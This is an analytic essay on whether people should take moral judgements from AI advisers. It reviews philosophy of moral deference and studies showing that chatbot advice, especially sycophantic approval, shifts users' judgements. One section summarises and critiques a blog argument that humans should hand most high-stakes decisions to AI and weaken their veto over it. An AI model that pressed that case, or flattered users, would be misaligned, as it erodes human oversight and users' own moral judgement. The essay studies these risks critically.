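A simple model shows how weak the daughter's agreement with the adviser can become as evidence that the adviser is right. Suppose a question about values has one right answer and one wrong one, the daughter starts with 50% trust in the adviser's answer, and her own judgement is right 70% of the time. If she judges independently, she will agree with the adviser 70% of the time when it is right and 30% of the time when it is wrong. By Bayes' rule, her agreement should raise her trust to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3), or 70%.

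Now suppose that some fraction of the time, *c*, she copies the adviser's answer while believing that she has judged for herself. She agrees with a right answer with probability *c* + 0.7(1 − *c*), and with a wrong one with probability *c* + 0.3(1 − *c*). After she agrees, the probability that the adviser is right is

(0.7 + 0.3*c*) / (1 + *c*).

| How often she copies | Agrees if the adviser is right | Agrees if it is wrong | Trust after agreeing | Trust after disagreeing |
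|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 70% | 30% | 70% | 30% |
| Half the time | 85% | 65% | About 57% | 30% |
| 80% of the time | 94% | 86% | About 52% | 30% |
| Always | 100% | 100% | 50% | She never disagrees |

She may be unable to tell which row she is in, because in every row she considers the advice, agrees and feels confirmed. If she copies 80% of the time but thinks she is independent, she will be 70% confident in an answer that warrants only 52% confidence. In the last row she is one of Goldman's followers. Asking more people like her would help only slowly. Ten people who copy 80% of the time would provide only as much evidence as one independent judge, even if they were independent of one another whenever they did not copy.

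Copying does not weaken her disagreement as evidence, however. She disagrees only when she has judged for herself, so disagreeing should lower her trust in the adviser to 30% no matter how often she copies. Copying does make disagreement rarer, from half the time if she never copies to 10% of the time if she copies 80% of the time. A dependent person should therefore take her occasional objections to an adviser more seriously than her frequent agreement.

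The 70% figure is invented, and nobody could measure the real one for values without the independent check that is missing. The pattern holds for any figure above 50%, because copying still weakens the evidence. But the model assumes that one answer is right whatever she comes to prefer, so it does not fit the account based on actual preferences.

A better objection to the step from the second premise to the third is that advisers can shape a standard by giving good reasons. Goldman allows that someone who hears an expert's reasons, looks for objections and finds that those objections fail has an opinion worth counting, even though it came partly from the expert. If the daughter gave a consideration more weight because of a point about broken hips, and would have rejected the point if it had been a bad one, she is not just copying the adviser's judgement. So the argument covers only influences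 that would have worked just as well for wrong advice, such as flattery, repetition or the order in which points were raised. She may find it hard to tell how much of the adviser's influence was of this kind.

The argument also applies to parents, teachers and friends, who shape the standards by which people later judge their advice. If parents bring up a child to admire obedience, the child's approval is poor evidence that obedience is admirable. But most adults have had many such influences, and can use what they learned from one to question another. Someone who talks over most of her decisions with a single chatbot has less to compare its advice with, and her friends' approval of that advice will add little if they use the same chatbot.

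### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

A person who cannot fully check an adviser still has to decide what to do with its answers. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, compares two ways to treat the output of an AI system that has proved more reliable than its user in some domain. Under AI preemptionism, the output replaces the user's own reasons for or against a belief, while under the total evidence view, the user adds the output to those reasons.

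The argument for replacing a person's own judgement with the adviser's is that mixing in the judgement of someone less reliable may make the result worse. Suppose the adviser is right about 90% of yes-or-no questions about falls, the daughter is right about 70%, and their errors are independent. They then disagree on 34% of the questions. If she always follows the adviser, she is right 90% of the time. If she follows her own judgement in half of their disagreements, she is right only 80% of the time.

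She can add reasons of her own and still follow the adviser. If she weighs the evidence correctly, she will side with the adviser whenever they disagree, but with about 79% confidence instead of 90%. When they agree, she can be about 95% confident. She loses no accuracy by including her own view, and she can use the drop in confidence to decide where to look for more evidence.

Lange rejects preemptionism for other reasons. A system with impressive results can seem infallible, so users may assume it has already considered everything they know. Where AI systems also select what people read, users may never see the evidence that would make them doubt the systems. Many systems also give no reasons to replace the ones the user gives up. A doctor who accepts a diagnosis without knowing which features mattered most may have no medical grounds for believing it.

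Lange's own version of the total evidence view is to defer by default, but to withhold or reconsider deference in any of four circumstances:

- The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- The user has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider. The daughter might know, for example, that her father hides his walking frame when visitors come.

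In all other cases the user defers, so in practice the policy is closer to replacement than its name suggests. Lange thinks few current AI systems have earned even this conditional deference. Narrow medical imaging systems come close if they have passed rigorous clinical tests and let doctors question unusual results.

Neither policy works well for the daughter's weights. Replacing her reasons makes sense only if the adviser has a demonstrated record, and McGrath's point about checking puts that in doubt. Adding the adviser's verdict to her own reasons is safer, but only if those reasons did not come from the adviser. Otherwise, she counts the adviser twice. She also has to notice when one of Lange's four circumstances arises, but if the adviser has shaped her standard, it may have changed what she sees as an error.

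### How well people judge answers they reached with AI

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, tested how well people can judge work they have done with AI. In the first study, 246 people in the United States answered 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test. They had to consult ChatGPT, running the 2024 model GPT-4o, at least once on each problem. They scored 12.98 on average, compared with 9.45 for people without AI in an earlier study by other researchers. Afterwards they estimated, on average, that they had answered 16.50 correctly, about 3.5 more than they had.

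The second study had 452 participants and its own group without AI. The researchers promised extra pay for accurate self-estimates to rule out that people had simply not bothered to monitor themselves.

| Group | Average score out of 20 | Average self-estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, with AI (246) | 12.98 | 16.50 | 3.52 |
| Second study, with AI (245) | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.82 |
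| Second study, without AI (207) | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.91 |

In the second study of *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, published in a journal in 2026, people with AI scored 3.6 points higher than people without it, but both groups overestimated themselves by about the same amount. Koch describes the gap between performance and self-assessment as widening with AI, but this study does not support that.

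Participants also rated their confidence in each answer. When one right and one wrong answer from the same person were compared at random, the person had been more confident in the right one about 62% of the time on average, compared with 61% without AI and 50% by chance. So people had some sense of when they were wrong, but not much. In the first study, 59% described relying heavily on the chatbot, often pasting in the question and accepting the answer. The average participant scored slightly below ChatGPT working alone, so people's checking did not improve on its answers overall. Those who reported more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores slightly more.

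The experiments used one kind of problem and a model that is now old. A current model would probably solve nearly all the problems, which would shrink the overestimate without making people better at spotting the model's errors.

Fernandes and colleagues could measure these errors only because the problems had an answer key. The weight of 0.6 has no such key, so applying their results to values is an inference. People who struggle to spot a wrong answer in logic will plausibly also struggle to spot a wrong weight, especially if they never see a result that would reveal the mistake. But the daughter knows her father and her own commitments far better than most people know admission tests, and she may resist a chatbot more readily when it contradicts what she knows.

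Her sense of certainty might not be independent either. Koch describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence an AI expressed, and the effect lasted after the AI was gone. If the same happens with values, feeling sure about 0.6 would be no better a check than approving of it.

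## Taking moral conclusions from an AI

Suppose the daughter somehow knew that her adviser was right about moral questions more often than she was. She would no longer need an independent check, but she would still have to decide whether to adopt its moral conclusions as her own. In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) imagines a phone app that answers moral questions the way a map app gives directions. He sees nothing wrong with relying on the map app, but he thinks there would be something wrong with people who relied on the moral app in the same way, even if they knew it was reliable.

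### Pure moral deference

Hills (2013) asks in *Moral Testimony* whether someone who wonders if it is permissible to eat meat may simply trust a friend's answer. In an earlier version of her example, which Sliwa (2012) quotes in *In defense of moral testimony*, Eleanor has always enjoyed meat but realises that eating it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking them through, she asks a friend she knows to be reliable, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it.

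Pure moral deference means adopting a moral conclusion only because someone else holds it, when that person's advantage is better moral judgement, not greater knowledge of the facts. If Eleanor trusted her friend because the friend knew more about how animals suffer, she would be deferring about facts, which Howell finds unproblematic. He is more troubled when people ask someone else to work out what their own values imply, and most troubled when they adopt a new basic value from someone else.

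The daughter defers on facts when she accepts the adviser's forecast of falls. She defers on what her own values imply when she lets the adviser decide how her belief in personal freedom applies to a man with a failing memory. She defers on the values themselves if she comes to think that safety matters more than independence only because the adviser thinks so.

In *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, Knutzen concludes that how people first get a moral belief matters less than whether they go on holding it on someone else's word. A person who learns from someone how far arctic foxes range may still have no other grounds for believing it 20 years later, and this is no failing. But if the same person had believed for 20 years that hunting the foxes to extinction was wrong, purely because someone once said so, we would probably be disappointed.

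Deferring to others on moral questions seems stranger than deferring on factual ones, and doubts about the adviser do not fully explain why. Howell imagines a man with amnesia who learns that he used to believe his wife's name was Lanie. He should probably trust his earlier self. But if he learns that he used to think abortion was wrong, readopting the view for that reason seems odd, even though his earlier self had no motive to deceive him. Disagreement among moral advisers does not explain the difference either, because deference seems even stranger on questions where nearly everyone agrees, such as whether it is wrong to torture people for fun.

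### What a person loses by deferring

Hills argues that deference cannot provide moral understanding, which is grasping why something is right or wrong well enough to judge similar cases oneself. Howell quotes her list of six abilities that come with this understanding. A person who understands why a conclusion is true can follow someone else's explanation of it and explain it in their own words. They can also draw the conclusion from the reasons and give the reasons for the conclusion, and can do both in similar cases.

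Her case against deference is roughly this:

1. People need moral understanding to have a good character and to do the right thing reliably and for the right reasons.
2. Deference can tell people that something is right, but not why.
3. So adults who can think about moral questions themselves have strong reasons to do so instead of deferring.

A daughter who knows only that safety deserves a weight of 0.6 will not know what to do when her father's memory gets worse, or what to tell a cousin whose mother is healthier. Hills accepts, however, that people should probably defer in some situations.

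A blog post, *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), accepts that deference leaves people without understanding but denies that they would do better by ignoring reliable advice. This seems right, because ignoring a correct answer does not teach anyone the reasons for it. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* objects that Hills's account is too narrow to explain why first-hand experience matters. If the daughter once sat with her grandmother in a locked ward, she may judge her father's case well even if she can't say much about why.

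Howell thinks understanding matters but cannot be the whole explanation. He imagines Urkel, who has mastered moral theory but has no moral intuitions. Urkel asks the app whether unnecessary pain is bad and whether one may hang an innocent man to prevent a riot. From the answers, he can derive and explain everything else. He has the abilities Hills describes, but he still seems to lack something important. Howell also imagines Ursula, who explains her actions poorly and cannot follow a sophisticated moral argument, but reliably does the right thing and has the right feelings about it. He finds her admirable.

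On his own account, a virtue combines beliefs, feelings and motives, while a belief that someone adopts by deference usually comes without the feelings and motives. A person can accept on a critic's word that Verdi's *Aida* is a great opera and have no wish to hear it. Similarly, the daughter could accept that her father's loneliness matters without feeling anything about it, and so fail to notice that he has stopped mentioning his friends.

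Howell finds the fault in the person, not in the act of deferring. He even suggests that people should almost always defer when learning a moral fact any other way would be impossible or a substantial burden. A borrowed belief also doesn't have to stay isolated, since everyone begins by taking moral views from their elders and most people later make some of those views their own.

Deference also has a drawback for other people. Howell observes that we expect those who disagree with us to defend their views with reasons, even when we think they are wrong, and feel let down if they only cite an authority. If the daughter's brother opposes the move and she can say only that the adviser recommends it, he cannot show her where the reasoning fails, and she cannot change his mind by pointing out something he missed. People correct one another's moral views partly by exchanging such reasons, and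 someone who only passes on a verdict contributes none of her own.

Philosophers who are wary of moral deference disagree about what is wrong with it. In *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, Fileva (2022) defends a moderate version of this wariness but argues that the explanations based on understanding, feeling, virtue and autonomy all fail.

### What a person risks by refusing

The main argument on the other side comes from David Enoch's *Moral Deference* (2014):

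1. Other things being equal, people ought to minimise their risk of doing wrong.
2. Someone who has a more reliable moral adviser can lower that risk by deferring.
3. So deferring is sometimes morally required.

Suppose the adviser were right on 90% of moral questions and the daughter on 70%, the same invented figures used earlier for questions about falls. If she always went by her own judgement instead of the adviser's, she would get plenty of practice in moral reasoning, but she would make 20 more mistakes in every 100 answers, and other people might suffer as a result. Knutzen, who thinks there is a general presumption against moral deference, agrees that refusing to defer can be reckless.

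Enoch also explains why deference seems suspicious even when it is justified. Moral emotions respond to the particular things that make an action right or wrong, such as a father's fear of being locked in, and not to rightness in the abstract. This comes close to Howell's view, since both he and Enoch can say that the daughter should do what the adviser recommends and that it would have been better if she had seen the reasons herself.

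Sliwa argues that moral deference is no more problematic than any other kind of deference, because people do it whenever they ask for ordinary moral advice. In one example, a couple wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more for their wedding. In another, a student cannot tell whether her friends are teasing a new girl or bullying her. They ask someone they trust, because they have an interest in one of the answers or because the other person is better at recognising unfairness or bullying. Sliwa compares this skill to reading X-rays, which improves with practice.

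Hills distinguishes taking advice, where people use what they hear to guide their own reflection, from simply believing what they are told. Sliwa replies that people should sometimes avoid further reflection. For example, a couple who want the money at stake might think about their friend's answer until they find a reason to ignore it.

She also argues that the strange cases are strange for reasons other than deference. If a man calls a friend to ask whether saving a drowning child is worth ruining his suit, the disturbing thing is that he does not already know. Eleanor's mistake is asking only one friend about a question on which thoughtful people disagree. Asking only one expert would be just as unwise if experts disagreed about whether a painting was a real Monet.

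Her explanation of Eleanor's case works because Eleanor cannot tell whose view of meat is right. It does not apply when a person knows her adviser is reliable on the question she is asking, and Howell thinks deference would still seem wrong in that case. Most of Sliwa's everyday examples are about applying a norm people already accept, such as fairness. They support the daughter if she asks whether it would be unfair to make her brother pay half the cost of care. They give less support to letting the adviser decide how much independence matters, although Sliwa doubts that anyone can sharply separate learning to apply a norm from accepting one.

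In *A plea for moral deference*, Sreenivasan (2015) goes further and denies that moral deference needs an excuse. He argues that children should defer to their parents because their parents have learned more about morality, and that this difference does not suddenly disappear when a child grows up.

### When a stranger bears the cost

Suppose the daughter's father still drives, although his eyesight is failing. She and the adviser agree about how likely he is to hit someone, but she thinks the risk is acceptable given how much the car means to him, and the adviser thinks it is wrong to let him continue. Whether she understands the moral reasons makes no difference to a cyclist on his usual road. If he hit the cyclist, her wish to work the question out for herself would be a poor excuse, given that she knew the adviser's judgement was better.

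Enoch's argument is very strong here, and the daughter can follow it without giving up much of what Hills and Howell value. Howell distinguishes deferring in action from deferring in belief. The daughter could persuade her father to stop driving this week while she keeps thinking about whether the adviser is right. She would defer in belief only if she took the verdict as settled and stopped thinking about it.

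Now suppose that she has a talent for painting and wonders whether it would be wrong to give it up, and that the choice affects nobody else. Some philosophers believe that people have duties to themselves, including a duty to develop their talents. If there are no such duties, she risks no wrongdoing and Enoch's argument does not apply. If there are, she is the only person who would suffer from a mistake, and she may reasonably accept a higher risk of making one in return for settling the question herself. This would be less reasonable if she were about to do herself serious and permanent harm.

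Her father's care falls between these cases. He would suffer most of the harm from a mistake, so she has a strong reason to listen to a better judge. But unlike the cyclist, he can speak for himself, and if he is of sound mind, his refusal to move should usually count for more than her conclusion or the adviser's.

### Moral competence and acceptable verdicts

We have so far assumed that the adviser is reliable. Developers and researchers usually assess a language model's moral judgement by comparing its answers with people's, but a model can give acceptable answers without much ability to work out what matters in a new case.

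In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to mid-2025 that tested the moral competence of language models. All but one tested the models' verdicts, and 52 compared those verdicts with a reference standard, such as the judgements of experts or paid volunteers. Only 33 asked the models to justify their answers, and only 3 tested whether a model could recognise that it needed more information. In almost all of the papers, the researchers had already picked out the morally relevant facts. The survey counted only one paper that made a model find those facts in a stream of raw information.

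A high score on such tests is therefore weak evidence that a model will respond well to a daughter's long, disorganised account of her family. The test cases were fixed in 66 of the papers, so newer models may have been trained on some of them. Snoswell and colleagues also point out that a model's understanding of moral concepts does not predict whether it will act on them. For example, a model could flatter a worried person even though it can explain why that is a bad way to treat her.

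If an AI adviser's verdicts really were more reliable than those of the person it advises, Enoch's argument would not require the AI to understand anything. People rightly trust thermometers, which do not understand heat. The AI's grasp of reasons matters more if the person wants to learn from it. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that people can gain moral understanding from testimony when it is a cooperative exchange and not mainly a matter of deference.

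An AI can easily give reasons, and the daughter can often assess them even if the AI didn't use them to reach its verdict. If it tells her that a locked front door would be especially hard on a man who walks every evening, she knows her father and can see whether this is true and why it matters. Once she holds the view for that reason, she is no longer deferring to the AI.

This works less well when there are good reasons on both sides. Howell describes Sam, who has written one excellent dissertation in favour of utilitarianism and another against it. He can explain what each theory implies in almost any case, but he has to ask the app which theory is true. A chatbot that argues equally well for weights of 0.4 and 0.6 could leave the daughter in Sam's position. She would understand both arguments and still have to compare them herself or take the chatbot's word for which is better. A system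 that asked her questions instead of giving verdicts might help her compare them.

### When millions consult the same adviser

Deference can make each person more accurate while making society as a whole less accurate. Suppose that 25 people vote on a moral question with one right answer, and that each is right 70% of the time. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they all defer to an adviser that is right 90% of the time, each person does better than before, but the majority is right only 90% of the time, because everyone is wrong whenever the adviser is.

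The calculation depends on people making independent mistakes, but they often share prejudices. It also depends on each person being right more often than not. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority in a group of 25 will be right about 15% of the time, and they would do far better to follow the adviser. A society that accepted slavery was probably in this position on some questions. People could in principle get both benefits by acting on the adviser's verdict and voting on their own judgement, but they would first have to form that judgement.

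Adam Smith thought people learn moral judgement by repeatedly imagining how an impartial observer would see their conduct. Cosmos Institute's *The Artificial Spectator*, an essay on Smith, argues that asking an AI instead would skip this practice and could produce "people who can receive moral judgments but can no longer generate them". The essay offers no data, so it establishes a possible danger but not its size, or how often people now hand such judgements to AI.

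### Handing high-stakes decisions to AI

Some writers would go well beyond asking AI for advice. In June 2026, a blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog argued that people should eventually let AI make most high-stakes decisions. The argument of *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* is roughly this:

1. AI systems could become more virtuous than people, more intelligent, and faster at making decisions.
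2. The future will be much worse than it could be unless someone answers several very hard moral questions correctly.
3. People are unlikely to answer them correctly, and would often ignore the right answers if an AI supplied them.
4. AI systems that reflect carefully on ethics and revise their values are more likely to find the right answers, or a good compromise if there are none.
5. So people should hand most high-stakes decisions to such systems once they meet certain conditions.

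The essay supports its first premise by citing the reasonable answers that models already give to high-stakes questions, but this is weak evidence because training on human approval favours answers that seem reasonable. The third premise has better support, since nearly every past society made terrible moral mistakes and people who conclude that eating meat is wrong rarely change what they eat. On the second premise, Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future governed by a compromise among reasonable moral views would have less than 10% of the value of the best one, and that a future nobody steered would have less than 10% of the value of the compromise.

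The essay gives three replies to the objection that handing power to AI would disenfranchise humanity. First, most future minds may be digital, so keeping power in human hands could exclude far more beings than it protects. On this view, the handover could happen simply by giving AI systems political rights. Second, people could keep control of the solar system and leave more distant resources to the AI. Third, voting may be valuable mainly because it leads to good decisions. People already elect representatives and do not let children vote, and the essay argues that the stakes could outweigh any value participation has in itself.

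The reply about digital minds depends on their being conscious and very numerous, and the reply about voting depends on a disputed view of democracy. Someone who thinks people are entitled to govern themselves even when others would govern better will not accept the reply about voting. Leaving people in charge of the solar system addresses part of that concern, but they would still have to trust the AI to keep the agreement.

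Bentham's Bulldog sets six conditions for handing most critical decisions to an AI. Some of them require the same moral judgement that the AI is supposed to improve on.

| Condition | What the AI must show | What people would have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | No hidden hostile motives, on strong evidence from its behaviour or internal workings | Which behaviour counts as a warning sign |
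| Philosophical aptitude | A real interest in moral truth, and sometimes views that people do not hold | Whether an unfamiliar view is an insight or a mistake |
| No lock-in | Willingness to revise its values | Whether a refusal to revise them is justified |
| Coherence | Stable preferences that change only for good reasons | Which reasons are good |
| Intelligence | Enough ability for the decisions it will make | Little that is moral |
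| Testing | Good decisions at low stakes, such as running a company | Whether the decisions were good or merely profitable |

In the essay, Bentham's Bulldog suggests that professional philosophers could say whether AI systems are better at philosophy than the best humans, and that researchers could build philosophy benchmarks. But when an AI holds a moral view that none of the philosophers share, they have to judge it by the standards they already have. Bentham's Bulldog says that people who want to know whether what an AI endorses is objectively valuable should ask the AI, once they are confident of its philosophical ability. This answer depends entirely on that confidence, which the author promises to discuss in a later piece.

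A defender can fairly reply that people only need to recognise a better decision-maker, not check every decision. Howell notes that someone who judges well on one range of moral questions can use those questions to test an adviser and then defer to it on others. Doubts about human judgement also count against leaving people in charge. This reply is reasonable for a gradual transfer of decisions that people can reverse. It is weaker for the most valuable decisions in the essay's argument, because according to the essay, people are likely to find the AI's answers to those strange and reject them.

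The essay compares a human veto over such an AI to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. But chess games have results, so even a beginner can find out that Carlsen is better. The essay also proposes that governments require the leading AI models to agree on a plan before they hand over power. Agreement among similarly trained models would be limited evidence that the plan was right. If the handover happened early, Bentham's Bulldog would want a legal process that let people take power back. To use it well, people would need to recognise that the AI had begun to choose badly, after years of letting it make most of their important moral decisions.

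## How AI advice moves value judgements in experiments and in use

Researchers have begun to record what people do with an AI's moral conclusions. Some have given people advice about everyday conflicts and compared their answers, and others have classified large numbers of real conversations. The advice clearly changes people's answers, but it is much less clear that it changes the standards they use to judge.

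### How far one piece of advice moves people

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three experiments with people in the UK, using everyday conflicts between self-interest and consideration for others. In one dilemma, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would sell for $300 online. Participants moved a slider to show what should be done, which the researchers scored from −50 for the selfish option to 50 for the altruistic one.

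In the first experiment, 189 people each read six dilemmas with four sentences of advice on each. Some people always got advice favouring the altruistic option, and the others always got advice favouring the selfish one. GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, wrote all the advice. People who read the selfish advice answered about 13 points more selfishly than people who read the altruistic advice. Nobody answered without advice, so we can't tell from this result whether the selfish advice, the altruistic advice or both changed people's answers.

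In the second experiment, which filled that gap, 490 people each answered one dilemma, exchanged messages with a chatbot about other problems, then read its advice on the dilemma and answered again. Their answers moved by 18.5 points on average, but this counts movement in either direction, including the small differences that appear whenever someone sets the same slider twice. The regression in the paper allows a better estimate of movement towards the advice, about 18 points for selfish advice and between 6 and 11 for altruistic advice. Altruistic advice had less room to move people if most of them already leaned towards the altruistic option, as they did in the third experiment.

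These figures probably overstate the effect of ordinary advice. Only three of the six dilemmas in the first experiment showed a clear effect when people thought an AI was advising them, and Landes and colleagues chose two of those three for the second experiment.

Flattering advice can also have a large effect. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants read about a conflict from r/AmITheAsshole, an internet forum where strangers vote on who was in the wrong, and imagined being the person the voters had blamed. They then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the other experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that sided either with or against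 them over eight rounds.

The table shows how much higher or lower people's answers were, on 7-point scales, after approving replies than after disapproving ones.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict | Rated quality of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
| Imagined conflict, human or AI label | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
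| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

A difference of 2.07 is about a third of the length of the scale. The percentages in the paper imply average answers in that experiment of about 5.3 after approval and 3.3 after disapproval, which are on opposite sides of the midpoint. Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the conflict, and 75% of those who had met with disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had met with approval.

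The experiments had no neutral reply for comparison. When Cheng and colleagues tried to write one, people often read it as approval. It is therefore unclear how much of each difference came from flattery raising people's opinion of themselves and how much came from criticism lowering it. The live chats also had no outside verdict on who had been at fault, so some people who came away feeling they were in the right may have been correct.

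The flattering chatbot approved of users about as often as leading commercial systems did. Cheng and colleagues had tested 11 models. On 3,027 general requests for advice, people approved of what the asker had done or planned to do 39% of the time, and the models approved 48 percentage points more often on average. On 2,000 forum posts where voters had blamed the poster, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. The rate on these posts ranged from 18% for Google's Gemini to 79% for Qwen, a Chinese model, according to The Decoder's news report *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*.

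For the general requests, the researchers counted only replies that explicitly approved or disapproved. That left 885 of the 3,027 for a typical model, so we can infer little from the figures about the many replies that did neither. The models are also at least a year old, and Anthropic has since reported less sycophancy in its newer models.

### Labels, track records and reasons

Telling people that advice comes from an AI seems unlikely to protect them from its influence. In the first experiment by Landes and colleagues, some participants believed that moral advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from Frederick Shields, a philosopher with a PhD. They rated the philosopher as more reliable, but his advice did not influence them more than ChatGPT's did. Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern with flattery. Participants trusted a reply less if they thought an AI had written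 it, but it affected their view of the conflict just as much.

Flattery had a stronger effect on participants who saw the adviser as more objective. Many described the flattering chatbot as "fair" or "honest", even though it would have taken their side whatever they had done.

Goldman thought an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence. In the second experiment by Landes and colleagues, participants had a short track record to judge the chatbot by and seem to have ignored it. The researchers had told the chatbot to give half of them useless advice on the earlier problems. When one person asked how to deal with teammates who weren't doing their share, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. These participants rated its advice about 71 points lower on a 100-point scale than the others did. Both groups then read the same sensible-sounding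 advice about the test dilemma, and the researchers found no difference in how much it changed their judgements.

Ignoring the record can be reasonable, because a good reason is still good when it comes from a bad adviser. Someone who judged the final advice on its merits could disregard the potted plants. If people were doing this, advice without reasons should have influenced them less than advice with reasons.

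The third experiment tested that prediction. All 663 participants received advice to take the selfish option, but the chatbot defended it in different ways.

| What the chatbot gave in support | Example from the laptop dilemma | Average movement |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible reasons | The extra $100 could pay for training or new equipment | About 10 points towards the advice |
| No reasons | A recommendation, then a neutral summary of the dilemma | About 7 points towards the advice |
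| Absurd reasons | Laptops become sentient and may feel unappreciated at $200 | About 7 points away from the advice |

The paper does not state the 10 points, but they follow from its other averages. The difference between 10 and 7 is small enough that it could be due to chance. Landes and colleagues conclude that people tend to adopt a recommendation because the AI has made it, unless something in the advice looks obviously wrong, an attitude they call "seems good enough". They had not predicted that absurd reasons would push people the other way, so that result needs repeating. They also cite an experiment by Krügel and colleagues with a life-and-death dilemma, in which ChatGPT's advice was no more persuasive with a short justification than without one.

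If they are right, most of this influence is the kind of deference that worries Hills, because people who would have changed their judgements just as much without the reasons have not gained much moral understanding from them. But both groups may have changed their judgements because the advice drew their attention to the money. The main reason to break the promise to the uncle is the extra $100, which everyone knew about from the start, and even the version without reasons ended by mentioning the $300 offer again. The plausible reasons were also not necessarily good ones, since participants in the first experiment had rated the selfish advice at only 39 out of 100, compared with 79 for the altruistic advice. A test would be more informative if the advice raised a consideration people had missed, such as the card game that the daughter's father would have to give up if he moved. The experiment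 may also have been too small to detect a true difference of a few points between the two versions.

Participants were poor judges of how much the chatbot had influenced them. Most said that it had not affected their answers. Those who read plausible reasons reported more rethinking than those who read none, although the two groups' answers had changed by similar amounts. These reports suggest that the earlier model of the daughter's agreement was realistic in assuming that she sometimes copied the adviser while believing she had judged for herself, and could not tell how often she did so.

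### Which advisers people prefer

In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, flattering replies left participants less willing to apologise. Participants still rated these replies as better, trusted the source more and were more willing to return to it with similar questions.

Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, seem at first to have found the opposite. They separated two things that an adviser can share with a user, the decision and the reasons for it. Their 121 participants, from the United States and the UK, first filled in a standard questionnaire about their values. They then read eight dilemmas, each of which set two values against each other, with replies from three AI advisers. One dilemma was whether to attend a close friend's birthday party or stay at home and prepare a work presentation. For someone who scored higher on caring for others than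 on achievement, the advisers replied along these lines:

| What the adviser shares with the user | Recommendation | Reason | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision and reasons | Go to the party | Being there shows that you care about her | 31% |
| Decision only | Go to the party | Turning up is good for your reputation | 29% |
| Reasons only | Stay at home | Caring for a friend over the years means not overstretching yourself | 40% |

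Asked which adviser they would want to consult about a similar decision, participants most often chose the one that had used their own values to argue for the other option. The preference was moderate compared with the 33% or so that each adviser would have received if people had chosen at random.

This does not show that people like advisers who disagree with them, because Park and colleagues never asked participants what they would do in the dilemmas. They assumed that someone who values care more than achievement would favour the party, but many such people might stay at home, and for them the third adviser was the one that agreed. Participants were also considering somebody else's problem and could see all three replies side by side. In the live chats of Cheng and colleagues, people were defending something they had done themselves and heard from only one adviser. People might reasonably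 want another perspective in the first situation and reassurance in the second.

The third adviser's replies also show how advice can change a decision without changing how much anyone cares about each value. In the reply about the party, the adviser gives a new account of what caring for others requires without making it more or less important. Similarly, if the daughter put independence first, an adviser could argue that her father would be more independent in a care home because he would no longer rely on her for everything. This would raise the care home's score for independence without changing the weight she gives to independence. She might find this easier to accept than an argument that independence matters less.

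### Handing over moral judgements in ordinary use

Park and colleagues also asked participants how much they would let the advisers do. In six imaginary tasks, such as answering a hostile public comment or screening job applicants, participants could choose one of the three advisers or none. They turned down all three in 12% of cases when the adviser would only be consulted, and in 38% when it would act for them. They did so in 27% of cases in a separate set of tasks, where the adviser would draft a message for them to review, but this figure is harder to compare because the situations were different.

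People whose questionnaires showed a strong preference for one value over a competing value refused to consult more often. The third of participants with the strongest preferences refused in 17% of their choices about consulting, compared with 5% for the third with the weakest. This was an exploratory finding in a small sample. If it holds up, the people who take value conflicts to an AI will tend to be those who weigh the two values most equally, as the daughter does, and a small push is enough to change their decision.

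All these choices were hypothetical. To find out what people hand over to AI in practice, Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors, Sharma and McCain, list an affiliation with Anthropic, which develops Claude. Outsiders would have trouble repeating the analysis on the same conversations, but the team has published its instructions so others can apply them to other chatbots.

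To protect users' privacy, the team had Claude models classify the conversations. A small model first discarded the irrelevant ones, and a larger one graded the rest for what the researchers call value judgement distortion potential. A conversation has this potential when the user delegates moral judgements to the AI, so that the AI's values could override the user's. The last column of the table applies the four grades to the daughter.

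| Grade | What happens in the conversation | What the daughter might write |
|---|---|---|
| None | The AI helps the user clarify her own values and offers several perspectives | "Help me work out what matters to me here" |
| Mild | The user sometimes asks for the AI's opinion but keeps the final say | "Do you think I'm worrying too much about falls?" |
| Moderate | The user regularly treats the AI as the judge of right and wrong | "Tell me if I'm being a bad daughter" |
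| Severe | The user systematically hands over moral judgement | "You decide what's right, I only trust you" |

Severe cases made up between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have at least 10,000 severe cases daily. The potential was concentrated in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were graded moderate or severe, compared with under 1% of those about software. These two percentages include false beliefs and delegated actions as well as value judgements.

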